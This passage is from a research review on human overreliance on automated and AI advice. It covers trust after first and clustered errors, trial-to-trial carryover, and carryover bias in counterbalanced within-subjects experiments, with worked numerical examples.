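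Five correct diagnoses may have had most of the effect that 20 would, since the aid had also been right throughout the practice session. A user who kept a tally would estimate the aid's accuracy at 90% after five correct diagnoses and 96% after 20, a small difference. People who saw 20 correct diagnoses without an earlier error also kept checking throughout the run. They opened 92% of the essential readings on average, with no significant change over the four blocks.

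The experiment also went partway towards a more direct test, because two groups saw a wrong diagnosis before any run of correct ones. If fewer people followed that early error than followed a first error after 20 correct diagnoses, the run could plausibly explain the difference, but so could practice or fatigue. The published counts cover only the error at the end, so they don't allow this comparison.

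The simulation stopped as soon as people accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the researchers then asked them what they had just seen. Of the 11 people who accepted the diagnosis, six had skipped essential readings. Another four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of those four said that a nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much lower. The remaining person knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway. Only four of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked.

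Counting which readings people open can therefore miss a good part of their overreliance. Eye tracking is another measure. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, describes a study in which radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked at those cases less often and for less time.

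### Trust and checking after the first failure

Participants in the life-support experiment also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. In the group whose aid gave 20 correct diagnoses before its first error, trust rose over three blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level. In the group whose aid also failed at the start, trust was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The second error lowered it again, but by less than a first error had.

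Wickens and Xu would have predicted this, and the final errors in the two groups followed equally long runs of correct advice. But people who had already seen an error trusted the aid less by then, so they had less trust to lose. The reported tests also compared the groups over the whole session, not whether one group's drop in trust was larger than the other's.

The early error affected checking for longer than it affected trust. People who had seen the error opened 97% of the essential readings, compared with 92% in the other group, and the gap did not narrow significantly as their trust recovered. Sanchez's participants also seemed to regain their good opinion of an aid before they went back to relying on it. Manzey and colleagues concluded that trainers might reduce overreliance by letting people experience an aid's failures.

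Following that advice means adding an error, not moving an existing one. The groups with an early failure saw two wrong diagnoses and the others saw one, so the experiment did not hold the number of errors constant. The experiment shows that an additional error at the start makes people more careful later, but not that an aid that makes a fixed number of errors does less harm when those errors come early.

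### Errors of a new kind

Seeing an error may protect people only against errors of the same kind. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a similar life-support task with 23 students. During training, one group's aid failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults, while the other group's detected all ten. The researchers told both groups that the aid might fail. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. It then handled two more correctly, missed the 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

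Among people who had seen no missed alarms in training, 80% overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, but only 22% overlooked the second. Among those who had seen missed alarms, 18% overlooked each fault, which suggests that the second was not simply easier to spot.

This is some of the best evidence for a first-failure effect in behaviour. One missed alarm seems to have made people much more watchful. Further missed alarms changed little among people who were already watchful, but those people had little room to improve, and the percentages come from only about ten people in each group.

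Even so, 74% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups, although the aid had failed at least twice by then. They had apparently learned that the aid could miss faults, but they still trusted its diagnoses. Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found the reverse in an earlier experiment, where wrong diagnoses during training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly but not to watch more closely for faults the aid had missed. So it makes more sense to count the first error of each kind than the first error overall. If experience with one kind of error does not carry over to another, that could also explain why so few of Sanchez's participants caught the one unfamiliar error at the end of the session.

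### Mammograms after ten correct suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, also began with a run of correct advice, but followed it with many errors instead of one. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, a standard system for describing findings in breast images. They saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, which were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten served to establish the system's credibility.

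The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists categorised correctly. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America.

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

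Radiologists' experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but helped considerably when it was wrong. But even the most experienced radiologists miscategorised more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists, but not that the ten correct ones at the start made them easier to mislead. If the 12 errors fell at random among the 40 mammograms, the first would have come at about the third mammogram on average, so most of the errors came after an earlier one. The accuracy figures combine all 12, so they cannot show whether radiologists were more likely to follow the first error than later ones. Every participant also saw the opening run, so there was no group without it for comparison. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported that the researchers also had no comparison with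 reading without AI.

### Whether a correct run builds trust

Jones and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the run, because their chat assistant's record over the four introductory conversations varied between groups. In the fifth, critical conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer.

The persuasion rates reported earlier for the always-right and always-wrong assistants come from an experiment in which the critical question was the one each participant had answered most confidently and correctly, so the assistant argued for the wrong answer. For people whose assistant had a perfect record, this was its first error. They accepted the wrong answer 67% of the time if they had learned after each conversation that the assistant was right, but only 38% of the time if they had not. A run of correct advice seems to make people more likely to follow the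 first error, provided they can tell the advice was correct.

Other experiments in the series included an assistant that was right half the time. In these two, the critical question was one the participant had been unsure about, and the assistant argued for the correct answer in about half the cases. The table shows how often it persuaded people.

| Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
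|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Persuasion was about 90% without feedback. Feedback confirming a perfect record barely raised it, while feedback confirming a bad record lowered it considerably. Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in such assistants starts high and "is lost rather than gained". If so, a run of correct advice preserves trust more than it builds it, which could also explain why 20 correct diagnoses had no more effect than five in the life-support task.

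But persuasion that starts at 90% can't rise much. It started lower on the questions that participants were confident about. Without feedback, the assistant persuaded 44% of people overall on these questions, and its record made no significant difference. When feedback confirmed the record, a perfect one raised persuasion 23 points above that figure and a bad one lowered it by the same amount. This suggests that people can gain trust as well as lose it.

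The results of the final experiment, in which adults recruited online all received feedback, are less clear. The assistant persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 90% after four correct ones, but the difference was not significant. However, the assistant argued for the truth in 80% of those first conversations and only about half of the later ones, which made the baseline too high. In a fairer comparison, where chance decided whether the assistant argued for the truth, a perfect record raised persuasion from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). Another version of this exploratory analysis gave p = 0.10. The gain is plausible, but the evidence that errors reduce reliance is much stronger. In the same experiment, the assistant persuaded only 55% of people after being wrong in two of the four introductory conversations.

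### What one critical trial can show

A run of correct advice followed by an error produces only one useful observation per person. Someone who follows the wrong advice may accept nearly everything the aid recommends, or may have been careless once. Researchers cannot repeat the trial to find out, because a person who has noticed the first error will have different expectations by the next one, so they need more people instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups in which 20% and 10% of people follow the wrong advice, an experiment needs roughly 200 people per group, about nine times as many as Manzey and colleagues had in each of theirs.

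The choice of case can matter more than the run. Without feedback, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 90% of Jones and colleagues' participants on the critical question when they had been unsure of their answer, but 38% when they had been confident and right. Persuasion in the second group had risen from 65% to 100% over the four introductory conversations. Nobody had told these participants that the assistant was now wrong, but the critical question was the one on which they were hardest to persuade. Rotating cases through the critical position would help separate the effect of the case from that of the run.

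In one experiment with the life-support task, five of 14 people (36%) followed the aid's wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. In the next experiment, which used the same version of the aid, three of 22 (14%) followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

A real language model may not follow instructions to give and defend a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues' models sometimes abandoned a wrong answer they had been instructed to defend. The share of conversations in which this happened rose from 0.8% in the first conversation to 9% in the fifth, which was the critical one. Among participants who disagreed at the start, the models persuaded 71% when the model held its position and 8% when it gave it up. Some of the planned first errors were therefore not fully delivered, so the results may understate how readily people follow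 a wrong answer that the assistant defends to the end.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the run by adding a group that works without the aid for the same length of time and then receives the wrong advice as the aid's first recommendation. That group would have the same practice and fatigue but would not have seen the aid give correct advice. To measure how far reliance falls after the error, experimenters would have to continue the session past that trial, and participants would have to learn that the advice was wrong. The result would apply only to runs of about the length tested. Manzey and colleagues noted that people outside the laboratory usually get to know an aid over months or years rather than a couple of hours.

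## Clustered errors and trust carried from trial to trial

An error's effect on trust can depend on how soon it follows the previous one. The classic evidence is Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could leave parts of the plant to automatic controllers or run them by hand. Their trust fell sharply when a failure followed reliable operation but changed little when it followed other failures. During a long run of failures, trust even began to rise. Sanchez thought that the operators had probably got used to a faulty system, and noted that their trust recovered promptly once the system worked properly.

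In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on the same kind of plant, Lee (1992) found that the effects of both brief and continuing faults on trust spread over several trials. An operator's trust on a given trial could therefore reflect a fault that had already ended.

Reliance also depended on operators' confidence in themselves. In a follow-up experiment in 1994, Lee and Moray found that most operators used the automation on trials where they trusted it more than their own manual control. An error could therefore change reliance by changing either trust in the automation or self-confidence. Someone who follows bad advice may doubt their own judgement as well as the aid.

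### Why spacing matters only if something carries over

The spacing of errors can affect total reliance only if something from one trial, such as lower trust or a habit of checking, carries over to the next. If each decision depended only on the case and the advice on the screen, three errors would have the same effect on total reliance wherever they fell.

Even then, clustering need not change average trust. Under the constant-rate rule described earlier, each error lowers trust by an amount that fades by a fifth per trial, regardless of when the other errors occur. Three errors therefore reduce trust, summed over all trials, by the same amount whether they are clustered or spread out, as long as enough trials follow them. Trust does fall further during a cluster. If it starts close to 100%, three errors in a row bring it down to 51%, whereas with four correct recommendations between errors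 it never falls below 71%.

The lowest point that trust reaches matters if people stop using an aid when their trust falls too far. A user who follows advice only when trust is at least 65% would follow the first two clustered errors, then reject the next three recommendations, one of them wrong and two correct. With the errors spread out, the same user would follow every recommendation, including all three wrong ones. Clustering would reduce this user's overreliance but also make them reject some correct advice.

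### Consecutive errors in a CAPTCHA task

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested clustering in 2023 using CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. An automated system either made a run of consecutive errors early, in the middle or late in the task, or made errors that did not come in a run. Its average reliability was the same in all four conditions.

Consecutive errors lowered overall trust. Trust was also significantly lower when consecutive errors came late than when there were no consecutive errors. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as an example of the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. They advised developers to avoid consecutive errors, especially late in an interaction.

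The lower trust after a late run of errors is hard to attribute to clustering alone, because the errors were recent as well as consecutive. A run in the middle would be a better test, because its errors could have the same average position as the scattered ones. If trust were still lower after the run, recency would be a less likely explanation. The peak-end rule also implies that an early run should reduce trust somewhat, because it contains the same bad moment as a late one.

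### A long phase of worse advice

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) studied a longer and less concentrated period of failure. The 131 participants, at Paderborn University and online, classified 216 images twice, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated.

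The advice had a 90% chance of being right on each of the first 72 trials. That chance then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks of 24 trials, and returned to 90% for the last 72. About 29 of the 43 expected errors were therefore in the middle third of the session. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times.

The fall to 75% did not clearly change the ratings. By the end of the worst block, trust had fallen and distrust had risen, and neither clearly recovered afterwards, although the next rating came after 48 trials of better advice. (The article's abstract reverses the direction of these changes, but its discussion and conclusion describe a loss of trust.)

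Performance did recover. Peters and Scharlau used the statistic d′, which is zero for guessing, to measure how well participants told the two categories apart. It fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 during the bad phase, then returned to 2.0. Participants' reported use of the advice also returned to its initial level. People apparently went back to using an aid they still trusted less, the reverse of the pattern with Sanchez's deer alarm.

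Performance is an indirect measure of reliance. Even someone who used the advice the same way throughout would do worse in the bad phase and better afterwards, because the quality of the advice changed. Separate switch rates for right and wrong advice in each phase would show whether people had become more selective.

The experiment also had no group that saw the same number of errors scattered over the session, so it cannot show whether clustering made the loss of trust worse. Without a group whose advice stayed 90% accurate, it also cannot show how much trust would have declined anyway over 216 images.

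### Constant and varying reliability

People may watch an aid more closely during an unreliable period and be slow to relax afterwards, so that some of their vigilance carries into the next reliable period. This could explain why, in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 experiment, people with several tasks caught more failures when the aid's reliability varied than when it was constant.

This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because lower trust and better monitoring can go together. But it means that avoiding clusters of errors to protect trust might leave people less prepared for a later failure. The 1993 study is mainly of historical interest for AI advice, because its participants watched for engine malfunctions rather than judging recommendations, and because varying the error rate changes more than the spacing of individual errors.

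### Whether people infer a fault or get used to errors

People might react strongly to a cluster of errors because three in a row suggest that the aid has broken, whereas one would expect an isolated error from a good but imperfect aid.

This inference makes clusters worse only if people believe that the aid can break during the session. If they think it was either good or bad from the beginning, each error raises the odds that it is bad by a fixed factor and each correct recommendation lowers them by a fixed factor, so the order doesn't affect their final belief.

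The result is different if the aid can break or recover between trials. Suppose that a working aid is wrong 10% of the time and a broken one 60%, and that after each trial a working aid has a 5% chance of breaking and a broken one has a 5% chance of recovering. The table shows the probability that the aid is broken immediately after each of three errors that follow a long run of correct advice.

| Spacing | After first error | After second error | After third error |
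|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive errors | 36% | 78% | 95% |
| Four correct recommendations between errors | 36% | 40% | 41% |

After three consecutive errors, the user is almost certain that the aid is broken, so a fourth barely changes that belief. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that failures had little effect when they followed other failures. But this explanation doesn't account for why trust began to rise while the failures continued, because further errors should not make a broken aid look better.

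That rise is the main evidence that people get used to errors. They may find repeated failures less upsetting or learn to work around them. The operators in the pasteurisation plant could work around failures by switching from automatic to manual control. People who cannot correct an aid or do without it might not adapt in the same way.

For short clusters, the evidence favours the idea that people infer a fault in the system. Participants in the CAPTCHA experiment trusted the system less after a run of errors than after scattered errors. If each further error in a run had soon begun to reduce trust less, they should have trusted it at least as much after the run. The study of repeated robot failures described earlier also found no sign that later failures damaged trust less than earlier ones. Peters and Scharlau's participants did not clearly lose trust until the advice had become much worse,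 as one would expect if they needed several errors to conclude that something was wrong.

However, their trust should then have risen again during the final 72 trials, when the aid was apparently working normally. The researchers describe outcome feedback only for the practice trials, so participants may have had trouble seeing the improvement. They may also have thought the aid was likely to break again because it had broken once.

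The two explanations lead to different predictions about an error that comes after the aid has recovered. If people have learned that the aid can break, a single new error could revive their suspicion and lower trust more than an error did before the cluster. If they have become used to errors, the new error should lower trust less.

### Separating carryover from differences between people

Comparing groups with clustered and scattered errors shows the overall effect of spacing. To see what carries from one trial to the next, researchers can regress reliance on each trial on what happened on the trial before:

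*R*(*t*) = *a* + *bE*(*t* − 1) + *cT*(*t* − 1) + *dR*(*t* − 1) + *u*

Here *R*(*t*) is reliance on trial *t*, such as the weight of advice. *E*(*t* − 1) is 1 if the advice on the previous trial was wrong and 0 if it was right, *T*(*t* − 1) is the trust rating given after that advice, and *R*(*t* − 1) is reliance on the previous trial. The constant *a* is the same for everyone, while *u* differs between participants and represents how much each one usually relies on advice. If *b* is negative, people rely less after an error than expected from their trust rating and previous reliance.

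Because participants rate their trust after learning of the error, *c* captures the part of the error's effect that works through trust, and *b* captures only the rest. A researcher who wants the error's whole effect should leave out the later trust rating. The rating also doesn't show whether trust is rising or falling. Yang and colleagues point out that two people can report the same trust at one moment while their trust is changing in different ways.

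Without *u*, stable differences between people can look like carryover. Imagine that half of the participants follow advice on 80% of trials and the other half on 40%, and that nothing that happens on one trial affects the next. When everyone's trials are pooled, participants follow advice 67% of the time if they followed it on the previous trial and 50% of the time if they did not. This difference is zero within each half of the sample, and it appears in the pooled data because most of the trials on which someone followed advice come from people who usually follow it.

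A separate term for each participant removes this problem but introduces a smaller one in short sessions. Suppose someone follows advice on exactly five of ten trials, in random order. After a trial on which they follow advice, they follow it on four of the other nine, so the chance that they follow it on the next trial is 44%. After a trial on which they reject advice, the chance is 56%. The analysis would therefore find a tendency to switch between following and rejecting advice, even though the order was random. Longer sessions reduce this bias.

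Placing errors at random also makes trusting and distrusting people equally likely to have just seen one, so stable differences between them do not bias a comparison of trials after errors with trials after correct advice. But participants determine their own previous trust and reliance, so analyses that use these as predictors need the participant term.

Lee's dissertation already included such differences in a model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases. The model accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in operators' use of three automatic controllers. The biases also corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so they were more than statistical noise.

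### Trust on one question and switching on the next

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether the trust people reported after one problem predicted whether they would switch to the aid's answer on the next. They pooled the trials on which participants initially disagreed with the aid, grouped them by the latest trust rating (0 to 10), and calculated a switch rate for each group. The correlation between trust and switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95 in three versions of the experiment, each with 20 or 30 participants.

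Trust predicted switching in these data, but the correlations do not show that a change in one person's trust carried over to their next decision. The analysis had no participant term, so the high-trust trials may have come mostly from people who trust and follow the aid throughout. Srinivasan and Thomason noted when evaluating their later interventions that someone with generally low trust contributes more of the low-trust trials. Differences between people can produce a correlation between trust and switching without any carryover. In Peters and Scharlau's study, participants' average trust correlated 0.43 with the share of disagreements on which they switched.

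Grouping the trials by trust level also makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual decisions. If the switch rate rose in equal steps from 30% at a trust of 0 to 70% at a trust of 10, trust and switch rate would be perfectly correlated across the 11 groups. With equal numbers of trials at each level, the correlation between trust and switching on a single trial would be only about 0.25.

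A better test could use the same data to compare each person's switching after high and low ratings with that person's own average. Since Srinivasan and Thomason generated the errors randomly, researchers could also compare decisions made after wrong advice with those made after correct advice.

### When following advice backfires

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, came closer to isolating carryover. In two online experiments with 1,511 participants in total, people estimated how likely couples who met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They first made predictions for all the couples before seeing any of the AI's, then went through the same couples again with the AI's predictions and revised their own. About half of the participants learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second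 date.

In this design, earlier advice could not have influenced anyone's first predictions. This is an important advantage over the usual sequence of answer, advice and revision, in which feedback on one trial can also affect the first answer on the next. The ten couples in the analysis also appeared in random order, so difficult cases did not always follow the same outcome.

Ahn and colleagues modelled the weight of advice on each trial from three measures of the previous trial: how far the participant had moved toward the AI's prediction, how much worse that prediction was than the participant's own first one, and the product of the two. The product captures advice that backfired, where someone moved toward a prediction worse than their own. The models also allowed for differences between participants.

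With feedback, people relied less on the AI after its advice had backfired (standardised coefficient about −0.19, 95% interval −0.30 to −0.09). Without feedback, the coefficient was close to zero (interval −0.07 to 0.12). Both groups saw the same AI predictions, so something about the cases or the way the researchers calculated weight of advice would probably have affected both. The contrast is therefore good evidence that learning of the bad outcome caused the drop, although the analysis was exploratory.

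In the feedback group, weight of advice on one trial positively predicted weight of advice on the next, so people who moved further toward the advice on one trial tended to do so again. The researchers also concluded from this that feedback generally increased reliance from one trial to the next, but the coefficient does not show an increase, because the same pattern could occur even if average reliance never changed. The random effects in the models may also not have fully removed stable differences.

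After advice backfired, people with feedback also made larger errors on the next trial, probably because they had become less willing to use an AI that was, on average, more accurate than they were. A short memory is enough to produce this effect, and the analysis looked only one trial ahead.

It also did not test whether two errors in a row lower reliance more than two separate ones. Adding a term for trials that follow two consecutive errors would test this. The second error should lower reliance by more than it would alone if people infer that the aid is broken, and by less if they are getting used to errors.

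### Errors that people do not notice

An error that people don't notice should have little effect on their trust in later trials. The absence of a backfire effect without feedback supports this, as do Jones and colleagues' results with the chat assistant.

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with robots. Their 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, they bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the participant's confidence in it into a score from −5 to 5.

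The score fell by 3.4 points after the robot failed to grip the bottle and by 2.5 after it froze. When the robot smoothly put a reusable thermos in the bin instead, the score barely changed, and 42% of the people who saw this thought the robot had succeeded. Each condition had only about 30 people, and after correction for multiple tests there was only weak evidence that the types of failure had different effects (p = 0.068). After more videos in which the robot succeeded, people generally saw it as reliable again, without any apology or explanation.

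Carryover can occur without outcome feedback, because people can see some errors for themselves, as Peters and Scharlau's participants evidently did when the advice became bad enough. But feedback also affects how people use advice. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, it raised weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on average, and the share of revisions that went beyond the AI's own prediction rose from 8% to 21%. An experiment with feedback may therefore poorly predict behaviour in settings where people seldom learn the outcome.

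The timing of feedback can also change how close together errors seem. A doctor who learns on Friday that an aid made three mistakes on different days may react as if they had happened together. Researchers studying clustering in everyday use would need to record both when the aid made each error and when people discovered it.

### What remains after a day or two

Most experiments end within a couple of hours, so they cannot show whether trust changes while people are away from the aid. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, measured trust before and after each of five 25-minute simulator drives, one or two days apart. The car steered and controlled its own speed, but drivers had to watch the road and take over if necessary.

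Among the 22 people in the first study, average trust rose slightly during each of the first four drives and fell slightly between them. Both changes shrank as people gained experience. Much of the increase lasted, since trust was significantly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first.

The slips in trust between drives are less certain. Nkusi and colleagues reported a significant interaction between the number of the drive and the time of the rating, but that test included the fifth drive, in which the car failed and trust fell. The interaction could be significant for that reason even if the slips aren't real. If they are real, people may have forgotten some of their good experience between drives, or they may have rated their trust slightly too high in the first rating after a smooth drive.

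In a second study with 23 other people, the car reached a limit five times per drive, announced that it could not continue, and gave the driver four seconds to take over. Trust was lower overall than in the first study, and Nkusi and colleagues attributed this to the limits. But these participants already trusted the car less before their first drive, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, so the limits may explain only part of the difference.

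In both studies, the fifth drive ended with an unannounced failure in which the car ignored a 10 km/h speed limit and kept going towards a construction barrier. People who had experienced the automation's limits reacted faster. Fifteen of these 23 people intervened only after passing the speed sign, compared with 19 of 22 in the other study. The faster group may have remembered from earlier drives that the car needed help, or may have had more practice at taking over. They had also met five more of the automation's limits during the final drive, so some of the effect may have carried over from minutes earlier rather than from previous days.

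Trust fell after the failure, but the participants had no further drives in the study. The study therefore shows how trust in a reliable system changes over a gap of a day or two, but not whether distrust after an error also fades.

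## Carryover between conditions and the limits of counterbalancing

If trust in a car's automation can last from one day to the next, it can probably also carry over from one aid to another in the same session. In a within-subjects design, each participant uses two or more aids or interfaces. If everyone uses aid A first and aid B second, the effect of the aid can't be separated from the effect of order. People start B with practice at the task, perhaps some fatigue, and whatever they learned from using A about when to trust advice. If they follow less of B's wrong advice than of A's, it may be because B's mistakes are easier to spot or because using A made them wary.

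The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half of the participants start with condition A and half with condition B. This removes only some effects of order.

### What counterbalancing removes

Suppose overreliance is 60% with aid A and 70% with aid B when people meet each aid first, a difference (A minus B) of −10 points. Practice lowers overreliance by 5 points in the second half of the session, whichever aid people are using. Those who start with A score 60% with A and 65% with B, a difference of −5. Those who start with B score 70% with B and 55% with A, a difference of −15. The average of the two differences is −10, the same as without practice. A period effect of any size cancels out if it is the same for both aids.

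Carryover cancels only if it is equal in both directions. In a hypothetical case with no practice effects, using A lowers later overreliance on B by 8 points, perhaps because A's mistakes are obvious and people learn to look for them, but using B doesn't affect how people later use A. The table compares this case with no carryover and with an equal carryover of −4 points each way.

| | No carryover | A affects B by −8 | −4 each way |
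|---|---|---|---|
| A, used first | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, used first | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A, used second | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| B, used second | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| A minus B, first period | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| A minus B, second period | −10 | −2 | −10 |
| A minus B, both periods pooled | −10 | −6 | −10 |

Equal carryover changes everyone's second score but not the pooled difference between the aids. One-way carryover shrinks that difference to −6, even with perfect counterbalancing. If using A lowered later overreliance on B by more than 20 points, the pooled result would favour the wrong aid.

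The 4-point error is half the 8-point gap between the two carryovers. Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that, in general, the pooled estimate converges to the true effect plus half the gap. Recruiting more people therefore makes the estimate of −6 more precise without bringing it closer to −10.

### Why carryover between aids is often unequal

Psychologists call unequal carryover asymmetric transfer. In the 1970s, E. C. Poulton, who had written about it since the 1960s, warned against within-subjects designs in general, arguing that exposure to other conditions can alter the effect of the one under study.

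In medical crossover trials, a placebo is unlikely to affect the active drug that follows it, but the drug may still be working when patients switch to the placebo, which would make the placebo seem effective (*Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*).

Reliance experiments are prone to the same problem because researchers often compare how well interfaces help people notice bad advice, and people who learn to notice it can keep doing so after they switch interfaces. The interface from which people learn more will then have more carryover, and the pooled analysis will understate its advantage, as it does for aid A in the example. Equal carryover is more plausible when people learn much the same thing in both conditions, such as when two layouts present the same advice with equally visible errors.

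Error placement can make carryover unequal even if two aids have the same error rate. Under the constant-rate rule described earlier, a user finishes with much more trust in an aid whose errors come first than in one whose errors come last. A user who assumes the next aid is like the last will therefore start with much higher expectations of it if the last aid's errors came first.

Carryover can also distort comparisons between working with an aid and working alone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to classify simulated tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A fictitious AI system was right about most samples but always wrong about one kind. In the second experiment, with 199 participants, one group classified 60 samples with the system's recommendations and the other worked alone. Both groups then classified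 25 more samples without help, and the people who had used the system kept making its mistakes.

Participants here carried over a way of classifying samples, which could persist even if their trust in the system had returned to its starting level. A baseline without the aid would be misleading if people completed it after using the aid. Counterbalancing would only halve the error, because only half the participants would complete the baseline before they could pick up the aid's mistakes. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning reduced the bias people acquired. But a warning may also change how far people follow the aid while they have it, which is what a reliance experiment measures.

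### What pooling assumes

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, work out what must be true for the pooled result to be correct. They use potential outcomes, the results that a person would have under each possible condition, most of which nobody ever observes. Call aid A condition 1 and aid B condition 0. A person's first-period result is *Y*₁(1) with A or *Y*₁(0) with B. The second-period result depends on both aids, so *Y*₂(0,1) is the result for someone who used B and then A, and *Y*₂(1,0) is the result for the opposite order. The difference between the aids in each period is then:

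first period: *τ*₁ = E[*Y*₁(1) − *Y*₁(0)]

second period: *τ*₂ = E[*Y*₂(0,1) − *Y*₂(1,0)]

pooled: *qτ*₁ + (1 − *q*)*τ*₂

E is the average over people, and *q* is a weight between 0 and 1. The first-period difference is free of carryover because nobody has used another aid yet. In the example, the first-period difference is −10 and the second-period difference is −2. A simple analysis weights the two periods equally (*q* = 0.5), which gives −6. The pooled result is right if the average difference is the same in both periods.

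Ho and Min give three assumptions that together guarantee this. One is equal carryover, which means that the average carryover must be the same for both orders. They define carryover as the difference between a person's second-period result and the result they would have had if they had joined the study at the start of that period. Researchers can't check this assumption directly, because nobody joins halfway through.

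The first condition must also not change people in other ways that affect their later results. Ho and Min imagine a trial of Ozempic in which patients taking the drug become more active. After they switch to the other treatment, their activity still lowers their blood sugar. In a reliance experiment, an aid that saves effort could leave people fresher for the next condition.

The remaining assumption is that any change over time is the same under both conditions. If practice helps people spot B's errors more than A's, the period effect no longer cancels out. Greenwald (1976) similarly argued in *Within-Subjects Designs* that counterbalancing may fail when conditions differ in how effective they are at different levels of practice.

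With only two orders, researchers cannot tell from the data which assumption has failed. *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024), which compared a chatbot with a conventional tool for drawing software diagrams, acknowledges this problem. Its crossover design protected the comparison from a general practice effect but could not separate carryover from a change in the treatments' effects between periods or from a difference between the two sequences.

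### Checks and a different way to randomise

Ho and Min's simplest check is to compare the results from the two periods. A difference of −10 in one period and −2 in the other would be a warning sign. But chance alone can produce a gap that large in a small study, and opposite biases can make the periods agree even when both underlying assumptions are wrong. Ho and Min therefore regard the check as a first step and not as proof either way.

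Researchers can also measure what the first condition may have changed, such as fatigue, and adjust for it. They should not adjust for the first-period result. Someone who used a bad aid is probably more skilled than someone who got the same score with a good one, so comparing them would introduce a new bias.

Ho and Min prefer to randomise people again before the second period, so that some use the same aid twice. Suppose that using A makes people 8 points less likely to follow wrong advice from whatever aid comes next. The four groups would then have these results in the second period:

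| First aid | Second aid A | Second aid B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 62% | −10 |
| B | 60% | 70% | −10 |

Carryover cancels out when the comparison is between people with the same treatment history. In Ho and Min's simulations, the first treatment changed a characteristic that affected later results. Randomising participants again after the first treatment recovered the true effect whether or not the analysis adjusted for this change, while the counterbalanced design recovered it only when the analysis adjusted correctly.

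This requires what people learn from A to affect their reliance on both later aids equally. If people became warier only when they switched from A to B, the differences in the two rows would be −2 and −10. Researchers could then see that something was wrong, whereas they could not be certain of this from the usual two orders. However, half of the participants never use both aids, so the study loses some of the precision that makes within-subjects designs attractive. Ho and Min still do not recommend a sequential design for estimating an average effect unless practical constraints require it.

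### Fewer participants or a cleaner comparison

In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one aid, so nothing can carry over from another condition. But people differ a great deal in how readily they follow advice, which makes it harder to detect a difference between the aids. A within-subjects design removes much of this variation by comparing how the same person responds to each aid.

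If scores vary equally in both periods, a within-subjects design needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as a between-subjects design for the same precision, where *r* is the correlation between a person's two scores. That is half as many if the scores are uncorrelated and a quarter as many if the correlation is 0.5. Liu and Zhang reanalysed a survey experiment with 453 people in which using both periods instead of only the first cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. Matching that precision with the first period alone would have taken about four and a half times as many people.

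Whether this is worth the risk of bias depends on the size of the study. Suppose that individual overreliance scores in the example have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the root mean square error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true difference of −10.

| Participants | First period only | Both periods pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 5.3 points |
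| 100 | 5.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 4.4 points |

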